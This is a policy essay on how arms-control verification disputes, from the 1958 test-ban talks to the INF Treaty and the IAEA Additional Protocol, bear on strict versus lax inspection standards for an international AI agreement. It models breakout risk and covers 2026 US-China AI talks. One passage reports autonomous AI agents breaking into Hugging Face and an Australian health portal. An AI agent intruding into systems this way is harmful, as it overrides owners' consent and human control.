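The case for starting strict assumes that the other side would sign a strict agreement. Several attempts to control nuclear and biological weapons failed after the parties disagreed about inspection, which gives some reason to doubt this assumption. The demand for inspectors may have been the obstacle, in which case a laxer standard would have produced a treaty. Or a government that did not want the treaty may have used inspection as an excuse to refuse. To distinguish these explanations, it helps to look at what happened when one side reduced its demand or verification technology improved. If inspection was the obstacle, the parties should then have moved closer to agreement, whereas a government looking for an excuse would have raised a new objection.

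### Why underground tests were hard to identify

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and people in many countries came to fear radioactive fallout. The National Security Archive (2003), which publishes declassified documents, describes the negotiations that followed. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether a ban on all tests could be verified. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide that a suspicious signal justified an inspection. The three governments suspended testing that autumn and began to negotiate a treaty.

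Underground tests caused most of the difficulty. An explosion first pushes the surrounding rock outward in every direction, while an earthquake, in which two masses of rock slide past each other, first pushes towards some seismometers and pulls away from others. Seismologists can see the difference in a strong signal, but in a weak one the first movement is lost in background noise. Weak earthquakes are also far more common than strong ones, so a government that wants to catch smaller tests has to rule out more earthquakes. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of doubtful events and look for signs of a test, such as fresh drilling or radioactive gas.

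Within weeks of the first session, American Air Force analysts reported on Hardtack II, a new series of tests that included underground explosions. They thought weak explosions would be much harder to identify than the Geneva scientists had believed, and they raised the estimated number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Washington published the main findings in January 1959, but the Soviet delegation refused to discuss them. The earthquake estimate later proved much too high, as the Soviets had suspected, but the American work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

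A second doubt arose in 1959. Pierce Corden, a former American arms control official, recalls the fear that a state might explode a bomb inside a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. The empty space would absorb part of the shock, so distant seismometers would record a much smaller event.

### From twenty inspections a year to seven

In June 1959 American officials discussed 100 inspections a year, which some thought very likely to catch any violation. John McCone, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed American nuclear weapons, replied that 100 would cover only about 5 per cent of the events below five kilotons. By the early 1960s the usual American figure was 20, chosen to sample a fifth of the unidentified events on Soviet territory. TIME's *Test Ban Chronology* dates the Soviet offer of three inspections to August 1960.

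| Date | Western position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 a year | 3 a year |
| November 1961 | Up to 20 a year | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 a year | 2 or 3 a year |
| February 1963 | 7 a year | 2 or 3 a year |
| April 1963 | Reportedly 30 over seven years | 2 or 3 a year, with a hint of withdrawal |
| July 1963 | None, if the ban left out underground tests | None |

The April figure comes from a contemporary newspaper report, Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, and works out to just over four inspections a year. President Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five, provided the two sides agreed on how inspectors would work.

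A misunderstanding made the bargaining harder. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, part of the US State Department's official history, the American negotiator Arthur Dean spoke informally twice with a Soviet deputy foreign minister in 1962, without an interpreter. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, then wrote to Kennedy to accept what he described as Dean's offer of two to four inspections. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. Khrushchev may have believed that he had made a large concession and that the Americans had responded by demanding more.

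Twenty was a fifth of the unidentified events, so there must have been about 100 a year. To estimate what the extra inspections would have achieved, suppose that five of these events were secret tests, that inspectors picked events at random and that they always recognised any test site they reached. Their chance of visiting at least one test site would have been 68 per cent with 20 inspections, 31 per cent with seven and 14 per cent with three.

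Inspectors would have done better than this by choosing the most suspicious events, and the statistician John Tukey was already working on how to choose them. Progress in seismology could also have made each visit more useful. If it had reduced the unidentified events to 35, seven inspections would again have sampled one in five. *Towards a Test Ban*, a March 1963 article in the Harvard Crimson, argued that recent advances made the American insistence on inspection look unwarranted.

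Daley observes that both numbers expressed a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Science had not dictated the figure of seven. Some officials had said as much in 1959, when Acting Secretary of State Christian Herter told his colleagues that President Eisenhower wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence". A modest chance of exposure might have deterred a government that feared the consequences, but conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted far more certainty.

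### The other disputes

Even a compromise at five inspections would have left much unsettled. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) traces a long argument about the organisation that would run the system. The Soviet Union wanted its own citizens to staff the posts on its territory, with one or two foreigners among them, while the Western powers wanted to exclude the host country's citizens altogether. By the end of 1959 both sides accepted a staff that was one third Soviet, one third American and British, and one third from other countries, but they then disagreed about which other countries.

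The governing commission was to have seven members. The West proposed three Western states, two from the Soviet bloc and two uncommitted ones. The Soviet Union proposed three from each bloc and one uncommitted state. It had also asked for a veto over seven kinds of decision, including sending inspectors, but by late 1959 it had given up, or offered to give up, most of these vetoes.

The gap had become fairly narrow by the spring of 1960. Then the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and the Paris summit collapsed. In 1961 Moscow demanded that three people run the control organisation instead of one, and in September it resumed testing. Jacobson and Stein report that experts thought the new test series must have taken at least six months to prepare, and more likely a year. The Soviet Union was therefore preparing to test while its diplomats were still discussing how to verify a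 ban.

Two refusals that autumn are hard to blame on inspection alone. On 3 September, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered a ban on atmospheric tests with no international inspection, and Khrushchev turned it down. In November the Soviet Union proposed an uninspected ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, together with an unpoliced pause in underground testing. The Western powers refused because the proposal lacked international control and because they wanted to be free to answer the Soviet tests with their own.

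### Sincere demands and convenient ones

The people who asked for inspections had different aims. Kennedy and his Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, wanted a treaty, largely to stop more countries from acquiring the bomb, and McNamara thought the United States would be at greater risk without one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, doubted that anyone could verify a ban on underground tests. They also argued in April 1963 that the country could keep its nuclear superiority "only through an energetic test program in all environments", an objection that even perfect verification would not have met.

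Both governments also used the talks for propaganda. When Britain suggested fewer inspections in 1962, Kennedy considered supporting the plan because he expected Moscow to reject it and take the blame. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA, lists the wish to win over public opinion among the obstacles to the talks, along with technical uncertainty and domestic pressure to resume testing.

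Khrushchev's objection was probably sincere. He called inspection a cover for espionage, and Eisenhower had valued it partly as a way to get qualified observers into a closed society. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A government with such a secret has reason to resist one inspection almost as strongly as seven. This would explain why his offer stayed at two or three while the American demand fell from 20 to seven.

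In *The politics of verification*, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher (1999) followed the test-ban debates from Eisenhower to Clinton and found that American assumptions about verification shaped domestic politics in ways that hindered stable agreements. Daley draws on her history to explain the dispute over decoupling. The method was physically possible, but a cheat would have needed suitable geology and would have had to dig an enormous cavity, contain the explosion and hide every other sign of the work. American opponents of a ban assumed that the cheat would manage all this and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as disqualifying. Supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what the cheat would risk if discovered. Neither side had to invent evidence, because the existing evidence did not settle how much risk was acceptable.

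*The politics of verification* (Van Der Vink and Paine, 1993), an article with the same title as Gallagher's book, similarly concludes that people could misuse technical arguments for political ends in later American-Soviet talks on limiting the size of tests.

Inspection was thus a real obstacle between Kennedy and Khrushchev, and also a convenient argument for Americans who wanted to continue testing. Even if the United States had demanded fewer inspections, the treaty might have failed in the Senate, where it needed a two-thirds vote. The National Security Archive judges that open opposition from the Joint Chiefs would have doomed it.

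### The treaty that left out underground tests

ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), a collection of American diplomats' recollections, explains that the Western governments had feared a treaty with weak controls would set a bad precedent for later ones. When the final talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections. The negotiators solved the problem of weak controls by narrowing the ban to tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each government could monitor from outside the other's territory. They initialled the treaty on 25 July.

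Khrushchev had refused such a treaty for years, so the absence of inspectors cannot be the only reason he signed. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and Kennedy had made a conciliatory speech in June. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, believed Khrushchev also wanted to isolate China, which was developing its own bomb and opposed the treaty.

The Senate approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963 by 80 votes to 19, after the Joint Chiefs had obtained assurances about further testing. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission were already preparing larger underground tests in August, before the vote. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but the superpowers continued to develop weapons through underground tests for almost three decades.

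Governments negotiating over AI could make the same trade. For instance, they could limit training in large data centres, where monitoring is easiest, and leave small clusters and research on algorithms unrestricted. The verification standard would look strict for everything the treaty covered, but competition would move to what it left out.

The United States stopped testing in 1992, and negotiators completed a comprehensive test ban in 1996. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reports that the treaty provides for 327 monitoring facilities in 89 countries and on-site inspections of suspicious events. Moscow had refused such inspections in 1963. Detection had also improved. The scientists of 1958 had hoped to detect most underground explosions above five kilotons, and by 2003 monitors could detect explosions above one kiloton in any environment with high probability.

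US politicians still disagreed about the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty after detection improved. The Senate rejected it in 1999, and George W. Bush had attacked it as impossible to verify or enforce. Some senators also worried about keeping old warheads reliable without tests, a concern that better detection could not address. The treaty can take effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. In 2023, Baker counted eight that had not. Russia withdrew its ratification that November, which made nine, and the treaty is still not in force.

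### The Baruch Plan and the biological weapons protocol

The first plan to control nuclear weapons went far beyond inspection. In March 1946, a committee reporting to Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. According to the National Institute for Public Policy's *Struggling with The Bomb* (2025), this body would have taken all the technologies involved in making nuclear weapons out of national control. The committee wanted the Authority to run the plants itself because it thought inspectors could not reliably police plants run by individual nations.

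Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added a provision that no state could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its own bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the weapons first and discuss controls later. It was also well into its own bomb programme and tested a weapon in 1949.

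Inspection was one of several reasons for the failure, and probably not the decisive one. Even under a lighter inspection system, Stalin would have had to stop his programme while the United States kept its bombs and its knowledge of how to make them.

Talks on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention failed more than half a century later. The convention had no provision for inspections, and in 1995 its members began negotiating a system of declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. The talks collapsed in July 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Daley cites disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls. Drug companies did not want foreigners to see their production methods, and governments did not want to reveal how they were preparing for an attack. Some developing countries also wanted to end restrictions on the sale of biological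 equipment, while Western governments wanted to keep them.

American officials said that the draft would not catch cheats and that it would expose legitimate secrets. Both could be true of the same inspections, because a short visit may reveal a company's methods without showing whether it makes vaccines or weapons. Negotiators had little room to respond, because giving inspectors more access would have exposed more secrets and giving them less would have made cheating harder to detect. The burden on companies and biodefence programmes was real, but the Bush administration also disliked the whole approach, so it is unclear how far these objections were the reason for American opposition and how far they were a pretext.

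### Why Moscow let inspectors in

In the 1987 INF Treaty, the Soviet Union accepted more intrusive inspections than those it had refused in 1963. Factory monitoring at Votkinsk was only one part of the system. *On-Site Inspections INF Treaty*, a history of the treaty's implementation, also has chapters on short-notice visits, missile destruction, base closures and checks of the initial declarations.

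Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985 and wanted to reduce military spending and tension with the West. He also had a good deal to gain from the treaty, since it removed American Pershing II missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. At a conference in Stockholm in 1986, his government agreed to let foreign inspectors observe military exercises on its soil, which gave it some experience with inspection before the larger commitment.

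Secrecy was also less useful to the Soviet Union by then, because American satellites had photographed its bases for more than 25 years and inspectors could no longer reveal the kind of weakness that Khrushchev had wanted to hide. Inspectors also had less to measure because the treaty abolished a whole class of missiles, so even one banned missile was a violation after the deadline for destruction.

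The American demand also changed. Washington first asked for the right to inspect any suspected site at short notice. When Moscow showed that it might agree, American intelligence agencies and defence companies objected to having Soviet inspectors in their buildings, and Washington settled for less. For years nobody had needed to think hard about how such inspections would affect the United States, because everybody expected the Soviet Union to refuse them.

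### How far the record can be trusted

Rivals do sometimes sign strict verification regimes, as the INF Treaty shows. The 1991 treaty on long-range missiles and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention later included inspections too. But the failed talks suggest that a government cannot count on getting a strict standard, even when the other side says it wants an agreement.

Strict inspection demands can be blamed for these failures only if a looser standard would have brought a treaty. For the Baruch Plan, there was probably no level of inspection that both sides would have accepted. For the test ban, the evidence is mixed. Khrushchev offered to accept three inspections but withdrew the offer in 1963, and the governments signed a narrower ban instead.

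Three failures and a few successes are also far too few to estimate a probability from, and they are not a fair sample. A government that expects a rival to refuse inspectors may never propose a treaty, which leaves historians no negotiation to study. If this happened often, the record makes strict agreements look easier to obtain than they were. But some of the talks that never took place would have failed for other reasons, and nobody knows how many such talks there were.

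For AI, how long talks take to succeed may matter more than how many succeed. Moscow's attitude to inspectors did change, but the INF Treaty came 24 years after the limited test ban. If AI changes as fast as Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect, a strict agreement that rivals accept only after a generation would come too late to prevent an early breakout.

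## How likely a strict agreement must be to beat a lax one

A government that insists on a strict standard may end up with no agreement. Whether it should take that risk depends on why a rival would refuse, and on how far the chance of a strict agreement can fall below that of a lax one before the lax proposal becomes the better choice.

### When no level of inspection will do

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) doubt that fear of cheating alone can explain why states so rarely limit their weapons. They reason that a state could prove it is not arming in secret by letting its rival inspect it, and that with enough inspection the rival would catch cheating at once and would not need to trust anyone. But inspectors who check a military base for banned weapons also learn how to attack the base. An agreement therefore needs enough transparency to make cheating unattractive,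 but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep its word.

In their model, one state monitors and the other decides whether to arm. In each round, the arming state can pay a cost k to try for a new weapon, and it succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the monitor detects the attempt with probability τ. A deal saves both sides the expense of an arms race or a war, and the monitor can pass on that saving, S, as a reward for compliance. For a deal that relies only on satellites and spies, Coe and Vaynman derive a condition which, if we ignore the discounting of future rounds, reads:

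[λ + τ(1 - λ)] × S ≥ λG - k

G is how much better off the arming state would be with the weapon than if its rival caught and punished it. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the state's expected gain from one attempt. With invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 2, G = 10 and k = 0.2, the right side is 0.8, so the monitor has to detect at least a third of failed attempts.

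If satellites and spies find fewer than that, the monitor needs inspectors, who bring back military information. Suppose the monitor would break the deal if that information were worth more than 2 to it in a conflict.

| Access | Attempts detected | Military value of what the monitor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies only | 10% | 0 |
| Visits to declared sites | 25% | 1 |
| Visits to any site | 50% | 4 |

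No deal is possible in this case because satellites and visits to declared sites detect too little, and unlimited visits reveal too much. Better bargaining would not help, but a device that raised detection at declared sites to 40 per cent without revealing anything more would satisfy both sides.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three arms races that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it expected the United States to use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. The inspections therefore never reassured anyone, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it could not otherwise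 be sure that Germany remained weaker. The powers did limit battleships, which spies could count without inspectors. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

They also think the trade-off explains most domestic opposition to arms control, since hawks would have less to object to if states could accept thorough inspection. The test-ban talks only partly support this. Khrushchev had a weakness to hide, but the American Joint Chiefs wanted to keep testing no matter how thorough the inspection.

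Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that a single round of cheating rarely succeeds, so the monitor has time to react. That assumption fits AI poorly, and agreement looks harder without it. If λ were 0.2 in the example instead of 0.1, the monitor would have to detect about 88 per cent of failed attempts. If λ were above 0.22, even certain detection would not deter cheating, because an attempt could succeed before the monitor responded. The model also assumes that everyone learns at once when an attempt succeeds, but the owner of a secret AI model could say nothing and keep collecting the rewards of compliance.

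What inspectors learn may also have high military value because, as Daley points out, one computing cluster may serve both commercial and military programmes.

### Terms that states expect to last

Even when some level of inspection would satisfy both sides, they still have to agree on one. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) separates the problem into two phases, in which states first bargain over which of many possible agreements to adopt and then have to enforce the one they chose. Earlier theorists had focused on enforcement and concluded that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a state that cheats then has more future benefits to lose.

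Fearon's model shows that bargaining is also harder when a treaty is expected to last longer. Suppose that a government loses 2 units for each year without a treaty, and that by holding out for a year it could win terms worth an extra 0.5 units a year. Over a three-year treaty, the better terms are worth only 1.5 units, so the government should sign now. Over twenty years they are worth 10, so it should hold out. Its rival can make the same calculation, so both may wait for years even though each would prefer almost any treaty to none. Both also have a reason to bluff, because neither knows the worst terms the other would accept. A government that refuses to admit inspectors may therefore be bargaining rather than giving its final answer.

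A credible promise to loosen a strict standard later should make the agreement easier to sign, because the parties have less at stake in terms that will bind them for three years than in terms that may be permanent. But a rival that expects to need the other side's consent to loosen the standard will bargain as if the inspections were permanent, so the promise helps most when the loosening is automatic.

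Shortening the term of the whole treaty would be a mistake, however. States comply partly to preserve the benefits of future cooperation, and a treaty with two years left offers few such benefits. It would be better to put the time limit on the inspections and leave the ban in force. Each renewal would still reopen the bargaining, and a government that expected better terms at the first review might sign early or save its concessions until that review. Fearon suggests that his theory explains the early Cold War arms competition better than the older view does, but the theory does not predict how much more likely an end date would make states to sign.

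### Spying, doubt and demands for more access

Coe and Vaynman treat the connection between detection and exposure as fixed. Daley argues that in AI, problems with detection and exposure will keep making each other worse. Suppose a state sends inspectors weekly totals of the computation used in each of its large data centres. Better analytical software lets the inspectors notice smaller hidden runs in the totals, but it also lets them work out how often a laboratory experiments and when it is preparing a new model. The state switches to monthly totals, and the inspectors become less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the treaty in the other country's legislature cite this uncertainty and call for visits to the data centres. The demand increases the fear of spying that led the state to withhold data.

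Daley thinks a technically stronger monitor can leave less room for agreement. Progress in AI also speeds up the loop, because it changes how much computation a dangerous model needs and so gives legislators new reasons for doubt.

The evidence for this loop is historical parallels, and the clearest one partly contradicts it. As seismology improved, the United States cut its demand for test-ban inspections from 20 a year to seven, so better instruments can reduce what a government asks for. But Kennedy wanted a treaty when the demand fell, and improved detection did not persuade the Senate in 1999. Daley's account probably best describes what happens when powerful people in one of the countries oppose the agreement anyway.

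Daley proposes that technical experts from both sides test the doubts together before negotiators commit. They would agree in advance on which evasions to try, let independent teams repeat the trials, and publish ranges of uncertainty, while keeping methods secret where publishing them would teach others how to cheat. A side demanding more access would then need tested evidence to support its demand. The precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the comprehensive test ban's verification system. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with separate national exercises. He expects such measures to slow the loop but not stop it.

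### The chance of signature

To compare a strict proposal with a lax one, the two-period model must also include the possibility that the parties sign nothing. Suppose that without an agreement the chance of a breakout is 0.5 per period, compared with 0.2 under a lax standard and zero under a strict one. Over two periods, the chance of at least one breakout without an agreement is 1 - 0.5² = 0.75. Cheating is decisive with probability 0.1, so the expected loss is 0.075H.

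At H = 100, this comes to 7.5. A strict start still costs 1.1 and a lax start 2.08. If the rival would certainly sign either, the strict standard is better. But suppose it would sign a lax agreement with probability 0.6 and a strict one with probability 0.4:

- Proposing strict costs 0.4 × 1.1 + 0.6 × 7.5 = 4.94.
- Proposing lax costs 0.6 × 2.08 + 0.4 × 7.5 = 4.25.

The lax proposal is now better. A signed strict agreement saves 7.5 - 1.1 = 6.4 compared with no agreement, and a signed lax one saves 7.5 - 2.08 = 5.42. For the strict proposal to do as well, its chance of being signed must be at least 85 per cent (5.42/6.4) of the lax proposal's, which is about 51 per cent in this example.

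A government that regards a decisive breakout as a far greater disaster can accept somewhat longer odds, but there is a limit to how much longer.

| Loss from a decisive breakout (H) | Share of the lax proposal's chance that strict needs | The same, if a lax standard can never be tightened |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95% | 69% |
| 100 | 85% | 61% |
| 200 | 79% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 53% |
| Without limit | 73% | 52% |

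The requirement stops falling because higher stakes make both a lax agreement and no agreement worse. Without an agreement, the chance of a decisive breakout is 7.5 per cent. A lax agreement that the parties can tighten later reduces it to 2 per cent, and a strict one reduces it to zero. Once H is so large that the cost of inspections hardly matters, the lax agreement therefore provides 5.5/7.5, or 73 per cent, of the protection of a strict one. On these numbers, even someone who equates a breakout with human extinction should propose a lax standard that the parties can tighten later if the strict one is only half as likely to be signed.

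The result depends on how dangerous it is to have no agreement. At H = 100, if the chance of a breakout without an agreement were 0.8 per period, the strict proposal's chance of being signed would have to be at least 88 per cent of the lax one's. If the chance of a breakout were 0.2, the same as under a lax standard, the threshold would be 61 per cent. People who think an unregulated race is very dangerous therefore have more reason than others to care whether the rival will sign.

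If the parties could never loosen a strict standard, the loss from it would be 2 instead of 1.1, and the strict proposal would have to be at least 99 per cent as likely to be signed as the lax one to be the better choice. A credible promise to loosen the standard later lowers that requirement to 85 per cent. Given Fearon's point about lasting terms, the promise may also make the rival more willing to sign.

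The model assumes that the chance of signature does not depend on the stakes, but it probably does. Daley notes that if a large lead in AI would be durable and decisive, the country that is ahead has little reason to accept even monitoring that only warns its rival. Belief in such a lead would therefore make a strict standard hardest to obtain when it is most desirable. If governments mainly fear losing control of the AI itself, higher stakes make signature more likely, because no country can expect to benefit from winning and all of them have more reason to accept inspectors.

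### After a refusal

The calculation so far assumes that if the rival refuses a proposal, there is no agreement. But a government whose strict proposal fails can make a laxer one. If the rival would sign that one immediately, the government loses nothing by asking for the strict standard first, and the attempt is worth making however small its chance of success. But talks take time, and the parties have no protection while the talks continue. The next table assumes that H = 100 and that any rival willing to sign a strict agreement would also sign a lax one.

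| Delay before the laxer agreement takes effect | Share of the lax proposal's chance that strict needs |
|---|---|
| None | Any chance will do |
| A tenth of a period | 27% |
| Half a period | 63% |
| A whole period | 75% |
| The laxer agreement never comes | 85% |

If a period is five years, six months of failed talks are tolerable, but five years of them are nearly as bad as a permanent refusal. The table also leaves out that a rival has a reason to turn down the strict offer if it expects a laxer one to follow, as Khrushchev could have after watching the American figure fall. The first offer works best if the rival believes it may be the last, but a government that makes this believable also makes it harder to come back with another.

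Another reply is that lax agreements offer less protection than the model assumes. A state that has signed one may stop looking for violations, cut its defences or restrain its research while the other side cheats. If a breakout were as likely under the lax standard as without any agreement, the loss from a lax start would be 5.05 at H = 100, and the strict proposal would need to be only 38 per cent as likely to be signed as the lax one. If the parties also failed to tighten the standard later, the lax agreement would provide no benefit, so any chance of a strict one would be better.

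This is the most serious objection to the calculation, because nobody knows how much a lightly inspected AI agreement would deter. The Soviet Union's biological programme grew after it signed a convention with no inspections, so a lax treaty can fail to restrain a determined cheat. Governments can reduce the danger by not overestimating a weak treaty and by continuing to spy on each other, which would also preserve some of their chance of detecting a breakout. But a treaty could still be worse than none if governments trust it more than its inspections justify.

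Defenders of the strict proposal can also say that governments change their minds. Vaynman argues in a later book that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible by making a rival's intentions less certain. States that had relied on informal understandings then protect themselves with lightly monitored agreements, while states that had expected to be deceived take a calculated risk on agreements with intensive verification. An AI disaster might have a similar effect.

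Such an event would improve the case for proposing a strict standard only if it made strict inspection more acceptable relative to lax inspection. If it doubled the chances of both, from 10 and 30 per cent to 20 and 60, the strict proposal would still have only a third of the lax one's chance, and it would need about 51 per cent to be the better choice. A frightening demonstration of what AI can do might make strict inspection relatively more acceptable if it resembled an accident, but one that looked like a military breakthrough could make the leading country less willing to accept inspection.

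### Where the United States and China stand

President Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The American statement uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next exchange was due by November, and that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose.

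Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the channel could operate, each government would have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for passing the reports on. He thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. That had become a practical concern after agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and an Australian government health portal. Triolo added that whether the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information, which is a much milder form of the difficulty Coe and Vaynman describe.

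A channel of this kind is not verification, because each government decides what to report and the other has no agreed right to check for omissions. The September agreement also does not limit what either country may build.

Before the November meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main result, as Bessent described it the next day, was that both leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not start major military action on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Trump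 also told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

It is not clear whether officials held the separate exchange promised for November. AsiaOne's report and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, which comes from Bloomberg, describe a conversation between the leaders but mention neither a session of the dialogue nor any discussion of verification. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, by 28 November, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. Compliance would be hard to check, since an outside observer cannot easily tell whether an officer or a program chose a target.

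The American position leaves little room for inspectors. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks, while Trump said he would not permit "globalist" regulation of AI (Veja, *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*). That same week, the United States tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips.

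Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to hold these discussions. By Daley's argument, the country in the lead would have less reason to accept monitoring, but talking is a much smaller concession than admitting inspectors. Chan considered an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

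## Whether to begin strict and loosen or begin lax and tighten

The parties can start with a strict standard and loosen it as evidence arrives, or start with a lax one and tighten it. Before they choose a standard, they can also build the registers, equipment and legal powers that strict verification needs.

The two-period model gives a rough comparison at H = 100. A lax start has an expected loss of 2.08 if the parties can tighten as soon as they learn that cheating is decisive. If new inspections take the whole of the second period to negotiate and install, the parties run the 20 per cent risk of a breakout twice, which raises the expected loss to 0.1 × 0.36 × 100 = 3.6. Parties that prepare for a period without signing anything face the 50 per cent risk of an unregulated race, so their expected loss is 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 5.05.

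| Sequence | Expected loss at H = 100 |
|---|---|
| Strict at once, loosened if unnecessary | 1.1 |
| Lax agreement while preparing to tighten | 2.08, plus the cost of preparing |
| Lax agreement without preparations | 3.6 |
| No agreement while preparing, then strict if necessary | 5.05, plus the cost of preparing |

Starting strict is best if the rival would sign and inspectors could do the work. If either condition fails, the ability to tighten in time is worth 3.6 - 2.08 = 1.52, or about one and a half periods of strict inspection. The parties also do much better if they prepare under a lax agreement than if they sign nothing until they are ready.

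### Two regimes that states tightened

The IAEA's older safeguards were a lax start. They neglected secret facilities because, according to experts cited by Baker, negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find and report them, thought most states could not master the whole process of making nuclear fuel, and considered wide access for inspectors politically unacceptable. In Iraq the intelligence agencies did not make up for this neglect. The IAEA later wrote that no government with strong suspicions had disclosed them. Some of the secret work went on in buildings next to those inspectors were visiting, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*. Iraq's secret nuclear programme came to light in 1991, after the country lost the war that followed its invasion of Kuwait.

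The IAEA could make some changes quickly. *The IAEA Strengthened International Safeguards Systems* (Lu 2015) separates the measures the agency could take under its existing authority from those that needed a new legal agreement. According to Baker, the existing authority allowed inspectors, for example, to demand design information earlier and take environmental samples, which reveal traces of nuclear material. The agency had held these powers for years without using them.

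Wider access required the Additional Protocol. About 70 member states took part in the negotiations, and some governments hesitated once they saw what burdens they might have to accept, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. The IAEA's board approved the model text in May 1997, six years after the discovery in Iraq. Each state could then decide whether to join. The Congressional Research Service (2017), which advises the US Congress, counted 148 signatories twenty years after the board's approval. A state with something to hide can stay out or leave. Iran applied the protocol for some years and then stopped.

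The Threshold Test Ban Treaty took longer. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in July 1974, agreeing not to test nuclear weapons underground at yields above 150 kilotons. Verification was only one cause of the delay. The Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a 1976 White House paper, explains that the administration did not seek ratification until it had concluded a companion treaty on peaceful explosions. The Federation of American Scientists records that both governments announced in 1976 that they would observe the limit without ratifying the treaty.

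The later dispute was about measurement. A seismometer measures the strength of a shock, but the same explosion produces a stronger shock in some kinds of rock than in others, so a test that looked slightly too large might have been legal. The Reagan administration suspected violations and wanted more accurate measurements. In the Joint Verification Experiments of 1988, experts from each country assessed the other's methods of measuring yield, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits their success with making ratification possible. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December, more than sixteen years after they signed it.

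### Whether AI would allow as much time

These delays did little lasting harm. A Soviet test of 200 kilotons would have broken the treaty without upsetting the nuclear balance, and Iraq had no finished weapon when it lost the war. Similar delays with AI might do more harm. If the chance of a breakout under a lax agreement were 20 per cent every five years, it would be about 23 per cent over a delay of six years and 51 per cent over sixteen. If the chance were 20 per cent every year, those figures would be 74 and 97 per cent.

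The inspectors' task would also change while diplomats negotiated. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train when the parties sign would take about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP six years later. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, would need 200 years to train the model at signing and about 100 days six years later.

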